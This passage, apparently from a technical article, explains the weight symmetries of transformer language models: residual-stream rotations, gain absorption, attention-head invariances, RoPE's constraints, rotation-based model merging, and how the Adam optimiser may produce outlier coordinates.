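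Sweeney checked the rules on seven trained models by applying random relabellings and measuring the largest change in any output score on five short prompts or, for the image model, five random images. Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-2-7B-chat, TinyLlama and T5-small received signed permutations. (T5-small belongs with the RMSNorm models because its normalisation, though called T5LayerNorm, does not subtract the mean.) BERT-base and the image classifier ViT-B/16, which use LayerNorm, received permutations only. No score changed by more than 0.000128, which is consistent with rounding error. When Sweeney flipped signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, the largest change was 105.8. In a TinyLlama model with biases added to the write matrices, leaving those biases untransformed produced a largest change of 10.1.

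The signs matter when moving weights between relabeled models. Sweeney trained an adapter, a small set of additions to a model's weights, that made Qwen2.5-1.5B classify the sentiment of film reviews with an accuracy of 0.945. When the same random signed permutation was applied to both the model and the adapter, the accuracy was 0.944. When the adapter was given the right permutation but not the sign flips, the accuracy was 0.523, about the same as the model without the adapter.

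### Gain absorption

So far, we have required the normalised vectors to rotate together with the stream. The function does not depend on this. In a pre-norm transformer, only read matrices receive the normalised vectors, and a read matrix can compensate for any fixed, invertible change in them. For RMSNorm with gains,

RMSNorm(x)W_in = (x / RMS(x)) · DW_in

We can therefore replace W_in by DW_in and set all gains to 1, which is called gain absorption. Every matrix that reads from the same normalisation layer must be multiplied by the same D. In an attention layer, these are the query, key and value matrices of all heads, and in a gated feed-forward layer, they are W₁ and W₃. We absorb the gains of the final normalisation into the output layer. The model now uses RMSNorm without gains, so the theorem applies, and the read matrices become QᵀDW_in for any rotation Q.

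The 45-degree rotation that failed before works once the gains are absorbed into the read weights. Let x = (3, 4), with gains (1, 2) and read weights (2, −1). Dividing x by its root mean square gives (0.85, 1.13), multiplying by the gains gives (0.85, 2.26), and the hidden unit receives −0.57. Absorbing the gains changes the read weights to (2, −2). Multiplying on the right by the rotation matrix with rows (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2 takes x to (−0.71, 4.95) and the new read weights to (2.83, 0). RMSNorm without gains maps the rotated x to (−0.2, 1.4), and the hidden unit again receives −0.57.

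One can even keep the original gains, if none is zero, by using D⁻¹QᵀDW_in as the new read matrix. Rotated versions of the model therefore still exist in the space of weights. The restriction to signed permutations applies only when every read matrix is multiplied by Qᵀ and nothing else. Sweeney likewise notes that the theorem describes changes that pass through the normalisation layers, not all pairs of weight settings that compute the same function.

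The relevant group depends on the purpose. For compressing a model, it doesn't matter if a rotation mixes all the coordinates. But it does matter for a list of the model's ten most important coordinates. A signed permutation turns that list into another list of ten, whereas a general rotation spreads each coordinate over the whole stream.

### Converting LayerNorm to RMSNorm

LayerNorm needs one more step, because it also subtracts the mean. Let

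M = I − (1/d)eᵀe

Multiplying by M subtracts the mean from a row vector, so xM = x − μe. The root mean square of xM is the standard deviation of x, and therefore

LayerNorm(x) = (xM / RMS(xM)) ⊙ g + b

In other words, LayerNorm is RMSNorm applied to the centred vector xM. Ashkboos and colleagues use this identity to convert LayerNorm models before rotating them, and Li and Shen give the formulas for the weights and biases with activations as rows:

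| Weights | Original | Converted | Converted and rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | W_E | W_E M | W_E MQ |
| Write matrix and its bias | W_out, b_out | W_out M, b_out M | W_out MQ, b_out MQ |
| Read matrix or output layer | W_in | DW_in | QᵀDW_in |
| Bias of the read matrix or output layer | b_in | b_in + bW_in | b_in + bW_in |

Here D and b come from the normalisation layer just before the matrix in question, and W_in in the last row is the original read matrix.

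LayerNorm's centring can be folded into the weights that write to the stream, and its gains and biases into the weights that read from it. The stream is a sum, and centring a sum is the same as centring each of its terms: (X + F)M = XM + FM, where M is the centring matrix. So if the embedding and all the write matrices produce centred vectors, the stream holds XM at every depth. This doesn't affect any layer in a pre-norm model, because each one reads the stream through a LayerNorm that would have subtracted the mean anyway. LayerNorm and RMSNorm agree on a centred stream, so RMSNorm can replace LayerNorm.

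After the conversion, giving RMSNorm's input a quarter turn turns its output in the same way. Centring (3, 4) gives (−0.5, 0.5), and RMSNorm returns (−1, 1), as LayerNorm did. Turning the centred vector gives (−0.5, −0.5), and RMSNorm returns (−1, −1), which is (−1, 1) after a quarter turn. LayerNorm would have subtracted the mean of (−0.5, −0.5) and left (0, 0). One therefore has to convert the model before rotating it.

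### A stream with one dimension fewer

The centred stream has d coordinates that always add up to zero, so it fills only d − 1 dimensions and the direction e stays empty. As long as LayerNorm is in place, the empty direction has to be e. After the conversion, a rotation can move it anywhere. Choosing a direction in d-dimensional space takes d − 1 numbers, which accounts for the 4,095 dimensions that separate LayerNorm from RMSNorm in the first table.

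One can also remove the empty direction without any loss. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers*, which proved the equivalence of the two kinds of model in 2023, does this without a rotation. Since the coordinates add up to zero, the last one is minus the sum of the others, so the model need not store it. The normalisation then computes the root mean square from the d − 1 remaining coordinates as

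√((Σ xᵢ² + (Σ xᵢ)²) / d)

and in each read matrix one subtracts the last row from all the others and then deletes it. The conversion and the compression cut the time for training and running LayerNorm models by 1 to 10 per cent. Ordinary RMSNorm models such as Llama offer no such saving, because nothing forces the mean of their stream to be zero.

The redundant mean also gives LayerNorm models a symmetry that is not a rotation. Adding any multiple of e to each row of a write matrix doesn't change the model's function, because every later LayerNorm removes it. Two LayerNorm models can therefore compute the same function with quite different write matrices, even when their coordinates are in the same order. The conversion removes this ambiguity, since W_out M is the same for all such models.

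In their classification of network components, Theus and colleagues place LayerNorm one step below RMSNorm, in a class whose symmetries they call semi-permutations. These are matrices that can split a coordinate into several weighted parts. If the number of coordinates has to stay the same, only permutations are left. Theus and colleagues can still rotate the residual streams of GPT-2 models, which use LayerNorm, because they first convert it to RMSNorm. The classification applies to LayerNorm without this conversion.

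The classification is slightly imprecise. The defining property of the class is that f(x) = f(αx) + f((1 − α)x) for every α between 0 and 1. LayerNorm does not have this property because, without a bias, it gives the same output for αx as for x, so the right-hand side is twice the left. Without gains, LayerNorm also allows many rotations that are not permutations. With distinct gains left in place, its symmetries are permutations, as the classification says, apart from the global change of sign.

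### Tied embeddings

In models that use one matrix for both the embedding and the output layer, rotation preserves the tie W_U = W_Eᵀ, but absorbing the normalisation gains breaks it. The output layer absorbs the gains D of the final normalisation and becomes DW_Eᵀ, while the embedding has no gains to absorb and remains W_E. In a LayerNorm model, centring also changes the embedding to W_E M. The converted model computes the same function but must store two matrices instead of one. For 50,257 tokens and 512 dimensions, the sizes in the small GPT-2 models that Theus and colleagues trained, the second matrix adds 25.7 million numbers.

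Keeping the output layer tied to the embedding rules out most of the rotations. If an RMSNorm model has the embedding W_E Q, its output layer must be QᵀW_Eᵀ. With final gains D′, the model gives the original scores only if QD′QᵀW_Eᵀ = DW_Eᵀ. The vocabulary is much larger than the width of the stream, so the columns of W_E are normally linearly independent and QD′ = DQ. If the final gains are distinct, Q must then be a signed permutation. A read matrix can be changed to D⁻¹QᵀDW_in to compensate for a rotation, but the output layer can't be adjusted in the same way because the tie fixes it.

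Adding a matrix instead makes it possible to keep a single embedding table. Since QᵀDW_Eᵀ = (QᵀDQ)(W_E Q)ᵀ, an RMSNorm model can multiply its final normalised vectors by the d-by-d matrix QᵀDQ and then use the rotated embedding table W_E Q as its output layer. The extra matrix has only 262,144 entries for d = 512, but the result is no longer a standard transformer.

### Normalisation after the block

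In a post-norm transformer, X becomes norm(X + F(X)). If the normalisation is RMSNorm without gains, it commutes with rotations, as before. With gains, the next layer's input matrix could absorb D, but the skip connection also carries the normalised vector to the next sum, and that path has no matrix to absorb D.

In post-norm models whose gains all differ in size, an unmodified architecture allows only signed permutations, even if the stream's coordinates can change from one block to the next. Gain absorption cannot add others. If the stream enters a normalisation layer in coordinates Q, it leaves in coordinates D⁻¹QD′, and the next normalisation allows only rotations, up to a common scale. For D⁻¹QD′ to be a rotation times a number c, we need QD′² = c²D²Q. This is the earlier equation with squared gains, so for such gains Q must be a signed permutation. For LayerNorm, only permutations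 and the global sign remain. Sweeney's proof also covers post-norm blocks, and BERT, which normalises after each block, passed the numerical check with an error of 0.000023.

### Dynamic Tanh

Some transformers have no normalisation at all. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced every normalisation layer with a function they call Dynamic Tanh:

DyT(x) = tanh(αx) ⊙ g + b

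where α is a single learned number per layer. They had plotted the outputs of LayerNorm in trained models against its inputs and found S-shaped curves that resemble tanh. For any one token, LayerNorm is a straight line, since it subtracts one number and divides by another. But tokens with extreme values have a large standard deviation and hence a flatter line, and together the lines form an S.

Dynamic Tanh does not have the same symmetries as RMSNorm, because it squashes each coordinate of a vector separately instead of dividing them all by the same number. Suppose that tanh(αxQ) = tanh(αx)B for every x. For very small x, tanh(αx) is nearly αx, so B must equal Q. For very large x, every coordinate of tanh(αx) is close to 1 or −1. The same is true of tanh(αxQ) if no coordinate of xQ is zero, and we can choose such an x with any given signs, so Q must turn every vector of signs into another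 vector of signs. Flipping the i-th sign in the input changes the j-th coordinate of the output by 2qᵢⱼ in absolute value, so 2qᵢⱼ must be 0, 2 or −2. Every entry of Q is therefore 0, 1 or −1, and Q is a signed permutation.

This argument does not depend on the gains, so absorbing them does not change its conclusion. Multiplying the whole stream by a common factor c is still a symmetry, because dividing α by c compensates for it.

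*On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives Dynamic Tanh from RMSNorm by decoupling the coordinates, which also removes the rotation symmetry. It proposes a related function, the Dynamic Inverse Square Root Unit, that treats outliers more like normalisation does. This function is also nonlinear and acts on each coordinate separately, so it does not commute with general rotations either.

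The freedom to rotate the residual stream is a by-product of the usual normalisation, and losing it seems to hurt performance very little. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama models of four sizes on 200 billion tokens, once with RMSNorm and once with Dynamic Tanh. At 7 billion parameters, the final training loss was 1.59 with RMSNorm and 1.60 with Dynamic Tanh. At 70 billion, it was 1.45 with both. Average scores on 15 tasks were the same at every size.

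## Symmetries inside attention heads and feed-forward layers

A rotation of the residual stream changes each read and write matrix on the side connected to the stream. One can also change coordinates on the other side, inside the layer, and do so independently in every layer. The activation function in a feed-forward layer rules out most of these changes, but an attention head has no activation function, so it allows many more.

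### Two products in every head

A head uses its query and key matrices only to compute scores. If z_m and z_n are the normalised vectors of two tokens, their score, up to the constant √d_h, is

(z_m W_Q)(z_n W_K)ᵀ = z_m (W_Q W_Kᵀ) z_nᵀ

Only the product W_Q W_Kᵀ matters. One can therefore choose any invertible d_h-by-d_h matrix A and replace

W_Q by W_Q A, and W_K by W_K (A⁻¹)ᵀ

because W_Q A · A⁻¹W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ. Suppose that a query is (1, 2) and a key is (3, 1), which gives a score of 5. If A doubles the first coordinate of every query, then (A⁻¹)ᵀ halves the first coordinate of every key. The vectors become (2, 2) and (1.5, 1), and the score is still 5. The softmax receives the same scores as before, so its nonlinearity doesn't restrict A.

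The values and outputs have a similar freedom. Let S be the N-by-N matrix of proportions that the softmax produces. The head returns

S(ZW_V)W_O = SZ(W_V W_O)

The attention matrix S multiplies the values from the left, so it mixes tokens but not coordinates. Replacing W_V by W_V B and W_O by B⁻¹W_O therefore leaves the head's output unchanged for any invertible B. If W_Q is also replaced by W_Q A and W_K by W_K(A⁻¹)ᵀ, any query, key and value biases must be multiplied by A, (A⁻¹)ᵀ and B respectively.

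A and B each have d_h² free entries, which is 4,096 in GPT-2 small, where the heads have size 64. In *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, François and Ravera (2026) count fewer dimensions because they transform the queries and keys only by rotations, which have 2,016 dimensions at this head size. They multiply the queries and keys by the same matrix, which preserves every dot product only if the matrix is orthogonal. Multiplying the keys by the inverse transpose instead would allow any invertible matrix.

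In some models, several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix to save memory. Those heads must then also share A and B, so the number of free matrices depends on the number of key-value pairs, not query heads.

### Reordering and splitting heads

An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order doesn't matter. The 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small can be arranged in 12! ways, about 479 million.

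One can also split a head into two. Theus and colleagues point out that, for any number α, a head with the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O can be replaced by two heads that both keep W_Q W_Kᵀ, one with α W_V W_O and the other with (1 − α) W_V W_O. Both heads compute the same proportions as the original, and their outputs add up to the original output. Splitting requires an extra head, so it relates models with different numbers of heads. With a fixed number, it applies only in special cases, such as when two heads already have the same query-key product, and part of the output can be moved from one head to the other without changing the sum.

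### What rotary position encoding removes

So far, the query and the key have met directly in a dot product. Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which Llama, Qwen and many other models use, puts a rotation between them. It multiplies the query at position m by a matrix R_m and the key at position n by R_n, so that the score depends on the distance between the tokens:

(qR_m)(kR_n)ᵀ = qR_{m−n}kᵀ

R_t divides the d_h coordinates into d_h/2 pairs and rotates the i-th pair by the angle tφᵢ. The first pair rotates by one radian per position, and each later pair rotates more slowly than the one before.

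Inserting A makes the score qAR_tA⁻¹kᵀ. This equals qR_tkᵀ for all queries and keys only if A commutes with R_t at every distance t.

If A commutes with R₁, it also commutes with the inverse of R₁ and with the sum R₁ + R₁⁻¹. The sines cancel in this sum, which leaves a diagonal matrix with the entry 2 cos φᵢ for both coordinates of the i-th pair. These cosines differ from pair to pair, and a matrix that commutes with a diagonal matrix can't mix coordinates whose entries differ, as with distinct gains in the previous section. So A acts on each pair separately.

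Within a pair, the two-by-two block of A must commute with a rotation of the plane, so its rows are (a, b) and (−b, a). This is a rotation combined with a scaling by √(a² + b²). Each pair therefore has two free parameters, and the whole head has d_h. For a head of size 64, RoPE reduces the query-key freedom from 4,096 dimensions to 64. The values and outputs keep their full freedom because RoPE is not applied to them.

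The earlier example shows how other matrices can change the score. Suppose the distance between the tokens produces a quarter turn, which takes the query (1, 2) to (−2, 1). Its score with the key (3, 1) is −5. If we double the first coordinate of the query and halve that of the key, the quarter turn takes the new query (2, 2) to (−2, 2), and its score with the new key (1.5, 1) is −1. If we instead double both coordinates of the query and halve both coordinates of the key, the score is still −5.

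Tran and colleagues reached the same group in their 2026 paper. They also found that sinusoidal encoding, used in the original transformer, leaves the freedom intact. It adds a fixed vector to each token's vector before attention, so the head receives shifted inputs but still processes them in the same way. GPT-2 also adds its learned position vectors to the stream, so the same reasoning applies.

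They argue that the smaller group makes attention with RoPE more expressive, since fewer of its weight settings duplicate one another, and that this helps explain RoPE's popularity. The effect is probably small. In a model 768 dimensions wide, the query and key matrices of a head of size 64 have 98,304 entries. Only 4.2 per cent of these are redundant without RoPE, and less than 0.1 per cent with it. RoPE also encodes relative position and helps models handle long sequences, which are more obvious reasons to use it.

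### Feed-forward layers

The activation function determines which symmetries the hidden units of a feed-forward layer have. GELU, which GPT-2 uses, allows only reordering the units. ReLU also allows rescaling each unit by a positive factor, which adds one continuous dimension per hidden unit. The bias b₁ changes along with the columns of W₁.

A gated layer without biases computes

(φ(ZW₁) ⊙ ZW₃)W₂

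The branch through W₃ has no activation function, so multiplying a column of W₃ by any nonzero c and dividing the matching row of W₂ by c leaves the output unchanged. Unlike with ReLU, c may be negative. But one can't mix the units of this branch like the coordinates of a value vector, because each unit is multiplied by its own gate. A permutation of the units has to reorder W₁, W₃ and W₂ together.

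### The whole group, counted

The table lists the number of continuous dimensions of these symmetries and of the residual stream's rotation for two models. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. LLaMA 65B, Meta's 2023 language model, has 80 layers of 64 heads and uses RMSNorm, RoPE and gated feed-forward layers. The counts for the stream are for weights with the gains already absorbed, and they exclude the common scale.

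| Part of the model | Allowed changes | GPT-2 small | LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | one rotation for the whole model (with LayerNorm, it must preserve the all-ones direction) | 293,761 | 33,550,336 |
| Queries and keys of each head | any invertible matrix; with RoPE, a rotation and a scale for each pair of coordinates | 589,824 | 655,360 |
| Values and outputs of each head | any invertible matrix | 589,824 | 83,886,080 |
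| Heads of each layer | reordering | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden units of each layer | reordering | 0 | 0 |
| Scale of hidden units | none with GELU; one factor per unit with ReLU or a gate | 0 | 1,761,280 |
| Total | | 1,473,409 | 119,853,056 |

*Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) gives the same total for GPT-2 small. The head symmetries contribute 1,179,648 dimensions, about four times as many as those of the residual stream. They are also easier to use because they don't require untying GPT-2's output layer from its embedding.

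Van Nierop counts 201 million symmetry dimensions for LLaMA 65B. This is about 83 million too many, because the formula allows any invertible matrix between queries and keys, and LLaMA's RoPE rules out most of them.

Since these dimensions have no effect on the output, one can build models without them. If the top 64 rows of a query matrix in GPT-2 form an invertible matrix T, choosing A = T⁻¹ turns those rows into the identity matrix, which one doesn't need to store or train. Van Nierop suggests doing this to save computation, but it removes only about 1.3 per cent of the parameters of GPT-2 small.

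Larger cuts limit what a head can compute. If a head used one matrix for both queries and keys, without position encoding, any two tokens would give each other the same score. To avoid this, *Your Query Is My Key* (SS, 2026) gives each head one matrix for its queries and uses the next head's matrix for its keys. This halves the number of query and key parameters. Small two-layer models still classified news articles with 0.900 accuracy, the same as with separate matrices. In a harder test, where the model had to recall which value a sequence had paired with a given key, accuracy fell from 0.227 to 0.065 at the smallest of the three sizes tested.

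### Is the list complete?

Anyone aligning two models needs to know whether the list of symmetries is complete, because if one is missing, differences that remain after alignment may still come from the choice of coordinates. Zhao and colleagues call a symmetry group complete if it relates any two weight settings that compute the same function.

*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo and colleagues, 2024) proved that, under mild assumptions, head permutations and the matrices A and B account for all the symmetries of a single attention layer without biases or position encoding. The proof first shows that heads whose products W_Q W_Kᵀ are all different cannot cancel each other out. If their outputs add up to zero for every input, then the product W_V W_O of every head is zero.

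If two layers compute the same function, their difference acts like a layer that has twice as many heads and always outputs zero. If some head's query-key product appeared in only one of the two layers, that head's value-output product would have to be zero. The assumptions rule this out, so each head of one layer has a partner in the other with the same two products. Two factorisations of the same rank-d_h product into a d-by-d_h matrix and a d_h-by-d matrix differ only by an invertible matrix, which gives A and B.

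The proof assumes that d_h is at most d, that both products of every head have the highest possible rank, and that no two heads of a layer have the same query-key product. Randomly initialised weights satisfy the rank and distinctness conditions with probability 1. Split heads share a query-key product, so the theorem does not cover them. In 2026, Tran and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem for RoPE under similar assumptions. Its symmetry group is the smaller one derived above.

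Wang and Wang (2026) make a broader claim in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*. They prove that the same group is the largest possible for standard attention and find the same reduction for RoPE, assuming full-rank matrices and a property they call head-wise attention controllability. They then give the symmetry group of a complete model as a product of one group per layer.

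This product cannot be the whole group, because it omits rotations shared by all layers. The result is better read as a statement about heads, which is how the companion paper, *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (Wang and Wang, 2026), describes it. Wang and Wang also tested GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Transformations from their group preserved the outputs to machine precision, while other transformations caused large errors. This confirms the listed symmetries, but testing some invalid transformations can't show that no other symmetries exist.

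Some of GPT-2's other symmetries come from its biases. A key bias b_K changes a score from qkᵀ to qkᵀ + qb_Kᵀ. For a given query, the added term is the same for every key, and adding the same number to all of softmax's inputs doesn't change its output. One can therefore set GPT-2's key biases to anything without affecting the model's output. (With RoPE, the added term depends on the distance between the tokens, so key biases matter.) The value bias is redundant too. Each query's attention proportions add up to 1, so the value bias contributes the same vector b_V W_O to every token, and one can move this vector into the layer's output bias.

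The key and value biases together add 18,432 dimensions to the count for GPT-2 small. LayerNorm adds more, because one can shift the write matrices along the all-ones vector or move gains into the read matrices. The total of 1,473,409 is therefore a lower bound. Van Nierop likewise warned that the group might not be the full symmetry group.

Less is known about feed-forward layers. According to the results Zhao and colleagues survey, permutations and positive rescaling account for all the symmetries of ReLU networks with one hidden layer, unless two units switch on at the same boundary. Networks with more layers can have additional hidden symmetries, which become more likely as depth increases and less likely as width increases. The survey also cites a theorem that describes all the symmetries for a broad class of activation functions, but these functions must have a second derivative of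 zero at zero, which excludes GELU.

The theorems about attention compare individual layers, so they don't rule out that two deep models compute the same function even though their layers do different things. Tran and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no complete description of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model.

### Merging fine-tuned models by rotation

Model merging combines several trained models into one by averaging their weights, and it works better if the models are close together in weight space. In *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, Binchi Zhang, Zaiyi Zheng and colleagues use the freedom inside the heads to bring them closer. For every head, they look for the rotation R that minimises

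‖W_Q¹R − W_Q²‖² + ‖W_K¹R − W_K²‖²

plus the same terms for the biases. The superscripts number the two models, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The best R comes directly from a singular value decomposition of a d_h-by-d_h matrix. A second rotation aligns the values and outputs in the same way. The researchers optionally add a scale factor, which multiplies the queries and divides the keys. For feed-forward layers, they search for the best permutation, but in the language-model experiments they matched only the attention layers.

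They fine-tuned two language models, RoBERTa-base with 12 layers and DeBERTa-v3-large with 24, on five datasets for recognising emotions and six for finding names in text. They merged the fine-tuned models in pairs, then merged all the models trained to find names and tested the result on datasets from another collection, CoNLL. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100, before and after matching. Fisher merging gives more weight to parameters that matter more to a model, and RegMean is designed to preserve each layer's outputs.

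| Test | Model | Simple average | Fisher | RegMean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | RoBERTa | 35.87 → 35.87 | 44.02 → 44.05 | 35.87 → 39.95 |
| Emotions | DeBERTa | 2.99 → 2.99 | 35.95 → 35.98 | 2.99 → 2.99 |
| Names | RoBERTa | 60.88 → 60.88 | 54.55 → 54.58 | 60.88 → 60.88 |
| Names | DeBERTa | 27.54 → 31.31 | 33.20 → 33.83 | 27.54 → 31.31 |
| Names, CoNLL | RoBERTa | 26.86 → 26.87 | 23.06 → 23.05 | 26.86 → 26.87 |
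| Names, CoNLL | DeBERTa | 10.80 → 23.30 | 12.53 → 18.33 | 10.80 → 14.06 |

The researchers conclude that matching consistently improves merging, but 11 of the 18 scores changed by 0.03 points or less. The clear gains are nearly all for DeBERTa on finding names, and the largest, from 10.80 to 23.30, still leaves a weak model. One likely reason for the small changes is that the fine-tuned versions of a model start from the same weights, so their coordinates have had little time to drift apart and a rotation has little to correct. There is also reason to be cautious about the RegMean scores, because before matching they equal the scores of the simple average in all six rows, which would be surprising for two different methods.

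The researchers also merged two vision transformers and tested the result on CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes. Matching raised the accuracy of the simple average from 7.60 to 10.22 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. With the best of the four merging methods, matching raised accuracy from 32.08 to 32.50 per cent, and adding the scale factor raised it to 32.53. They matched one layer at a time and kept the merged model with the best validation score, so some of these small gains may come from that selection.

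Matching a pair of language models took less than two seconds, while fine-tuning DeBERTa on one dataset took about three and a half hours. In a separate test with DeBERTa, most of the benefit came from matching the early layers, and the loss fell sharply once the first five were matched.

None of these three models uses RoPE. In a model that does, a general rotation of the queries and keys would change the function, so the search has to be limited to a rotation and a scale for each pair of coordinates. Tran and colleagues developed a matching method that searches this limited set for models with RoPE and all invertible matrices for models without it.

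## Why trained models still favour particular coordinates

The rotation theorem describes the function a model computes, but it does not determine which of the model's many rotated versions training will produce. If all versions were equally likely, the coordinates of a trained residual stream would behave like directions chosen at random. In most language models, however, a few coordinates take values many times larger than the rest on almost any text. Such a stream has a privileged basis, a set of coordinate axes along which activations behave differently than they do along random directions.

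Something in training must therefore break the symmetry. The main suspect is the optimiser, the rule for changing the weights at each step.

### Training without preferred directions

Training starts from random weights θ₀ and changes them step by step to lower the loss L, which measures the errors in the model's predictions. Let θ·Q be the weights θ after rotating the residual stream by Q. Training favours no direction of the stream if three conditions hold for every rotation Q:

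1. Rotating the stream leaves the loss unchanged, so L(θ·Q) = L(θ).
2. The initial weights θ₀·Q are as likely as θ₀.
3. The optimiser commutes with Q. If training takes θ₀ to θₜ, it takes θ₀·Q to θₜ·Q.

Training is then equally likely to produce the weights θₜ·Q and θₜ. A single run still ends at one setting, but over many runs the coordinate axes are no more special than other directions. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) makes this argument for fully connected networks and rotations of their inputs.

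Rotating the residual stream leaves the loss unchanged only if RMSNorm has no gains or a single gain shared by all coordinates. Separate gains for each coordinate break this symmetry during training, although one can absorb them into the adjacent weight matrices afterwards.

The condition on the initial weights holds if the entries of each matrix are drawn independently from one normal distribution with mean zero. The joint probability density of the entries then depends only on the sum of their squares, which a rotation preserves. For other symmetric distributions, *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) guarantees symmetry only under permutations and sign changes.

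Gradient descent commutes with rotations, meaning that rotating the weights and then taking a step gives the same result as taking the step and then rotating. Each step changes the weights by −η∇L, where the gradient ∇L lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and the learning rate η sets the step size. The rotated model has the same loss, so its gradient, and therefore its step, is the original one rotated in the same way as the weights. This also holds with momentum, which replaces the gradient with a weighted sum of past gradients, and for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of texts, as long as the original and rotated models see the same batches.

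Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, works differently. For every weight, it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and changes the weight by

−η m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Weights with small gradients thus move about as far as weights with large ones. On the first step, m/√v is just the sign of the gradient, once Adam has corrected for averages that start at zero. So every weight with a non-zero gradient moves by η.

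In an example with two weights, the gradient is (3, 4) and the learning rate is 0.1. Multiplying the gradient, written as a row vector, by the rotation matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) gives (5, 0).

| | Original coordinates | Rotated coordinates | Rotated result, turned back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 4) | (5, 0) | (3, 4) |
| Gradient descent step | (−0.3, −0.4) | (−0.5, 0) | (−0.3, −0.4) |
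| First Adam step | (−0.1, −0.1) | (−0.1, 0) | (−0.06, −0.08) |

Gradient descent takes the same step in both coordinate systems. Adam moves diagonally in the original coordinates, but directly against the gradient in the rotated ones, where the gradient lies along an axis.

Adam commutes with signed permutations, because reordering the weights only reorders their running averages, and squaring the gradients removes their signs. RMSNorm allows the same symmetries when distinct gains stay in place. Adam can therefore favour the coordinate axes over other directions, but it doesn't favour one axis over another. If two models trained from different random weights both develop large coordinates, there is no reason to expect them at the same positions.

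Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, shows that an optimiser using only the current gradient matrix G commutes with every rotation G → GQ if and only if its update has the form H(GGᵀ)G, where H is any matrix computed from GGᵀ. Updates of this form commute with rotations because (GQ)(GQ)ᵀ = GGᵀ, which leaves H unchanged. Singh analyses optimisers with memory separately and finds that momentum, Shampoo and Muon commute with rotations, while Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor do not.

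Singh also trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function, but with the queries and keys of one model rotated inside each head. Under gradient descent the two models remained equivalent. Under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their products W_Q W_Kᵀ differed by 56 per cent. The experiment did not rotate the residual stream, but Adam rescales the updates to all weights in the same way.

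The standard coordinates seem to help Adam. Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024), in *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity*, trained GPT-2 with Adam after rotating the weight space. The loss fell much more slowly than without the rotation, and also more slowly than with a variant of Adam that uses one adaptive rate for all weights.

None of this proves that Adam produces large coordinates in the residual stream. It only removes the guarantee that there will be none.

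### Outlier coordinates in a 200-million-parameter model

Tim Dettmers reported that some residual stream coordinates in large transformers reach up to 20 times the size of any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-dimensional stream. They ran 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens through it and counted the coordinates whose absolute value ever exceeded 6. A typical layer had between 20 and 60 of these outliers, and the number grew with depth.

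The threshold of 6 is somewhat arbitrary, so they also measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For a stream vector x whose coordinates have mean μ, it is

Kurt(x) = (1/d) Σ (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / ((1/d) Σ (xᵢ − μ)²)²

The fourth power gives large coordinates much more weight. If half of the coordinates are 1 and half are −1, the kurtosis is 1. It is 3 for Gaussian numbers and close to d if a single coordinate dominates. Many researchers subtract 3 and report the excess kurtosis, so that Gaussian numbers score 0.

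Without a privileged basis, each feature the model represents should occupy a random direction. In a high-dimensional space, the coordinates of a random direction, or of a sum of random directions, are approximately Gaussian, so their kurtosis should average 3 over many tokens. A higher value implies a privileged basis, but Elhage and colleagues point out that a value of 3 doesn't rule one out, because features could lie along the axes and still have Gaussian sizes.

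In the trained model, the kurtosis of the activations was far above 3. When the researchers multiplied the same activations by a fixed random rotation, it fell to almost exactly 3. The heavy tails were therefore specific to the stream's original axes.

LayerNorm was the first suspected cause, because its mean and gains depend on the coordinates. Replacing it with an RMSNorm that has a single learned gain removes this dependence, since rotating the input then rotates the output in the same way. A model trained with this change performed as well as the original, but its outliers were just as strong or slightly stronger.

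Limited numerical precision was another possible cause. Computers round numbers, and a small number loses digits when added to a large one, so keeping large and small features in separate coordinates might help. To test this, the researchers rotated the trained RMSNorm model by random matrices, as the theorem allows. The average loss rose slightly from its baseline of about 3.02, but by much less than the variation between random seeds, so the trained model did not need its preferred coordinates to work.

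Rounding might still matter during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. One model used the same rotation for every layer, and the other used a separate rotation for each read from the stream and each write to it. Both models learned essentially as well as the original.

| Model | Kurtosis in the stream | Kurtosis in the coordinates that feed-forward layers read |
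|---|---|---|
| No added rotation | far above 3 | far above 3 |
| One shared rotation | about 3 | far above 3 |
| Independent rotations | about 3 | slightly above 3, mostly in early layers |

With one shared rotation, the model is an ordinary transformer that stores its residual stream in different coordinates. In exact arithmetic, it would train as before, so this experiment mainly tests the effect of rounding. If rounding in the stream caused the outliers, they should have appeared in the stored coordinates, but they stayed in the coordinates of the weight matrices. With independent rotations, the axes of different weight matrices point in different directions of the stream, and the outliers almost disappeared. Apparently, a single layer can produce only weak outliers, and strong ones appear when all layers favour the same axes.

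Adam rescales gradients in exactly those weight coordinates, and Elhage and colleagues concluded that Adam was the most likely cause. They reached this conclusion by elimination, however, and did not rule out that some unidentified mechanism also contributed.

### Changing only the optimiser

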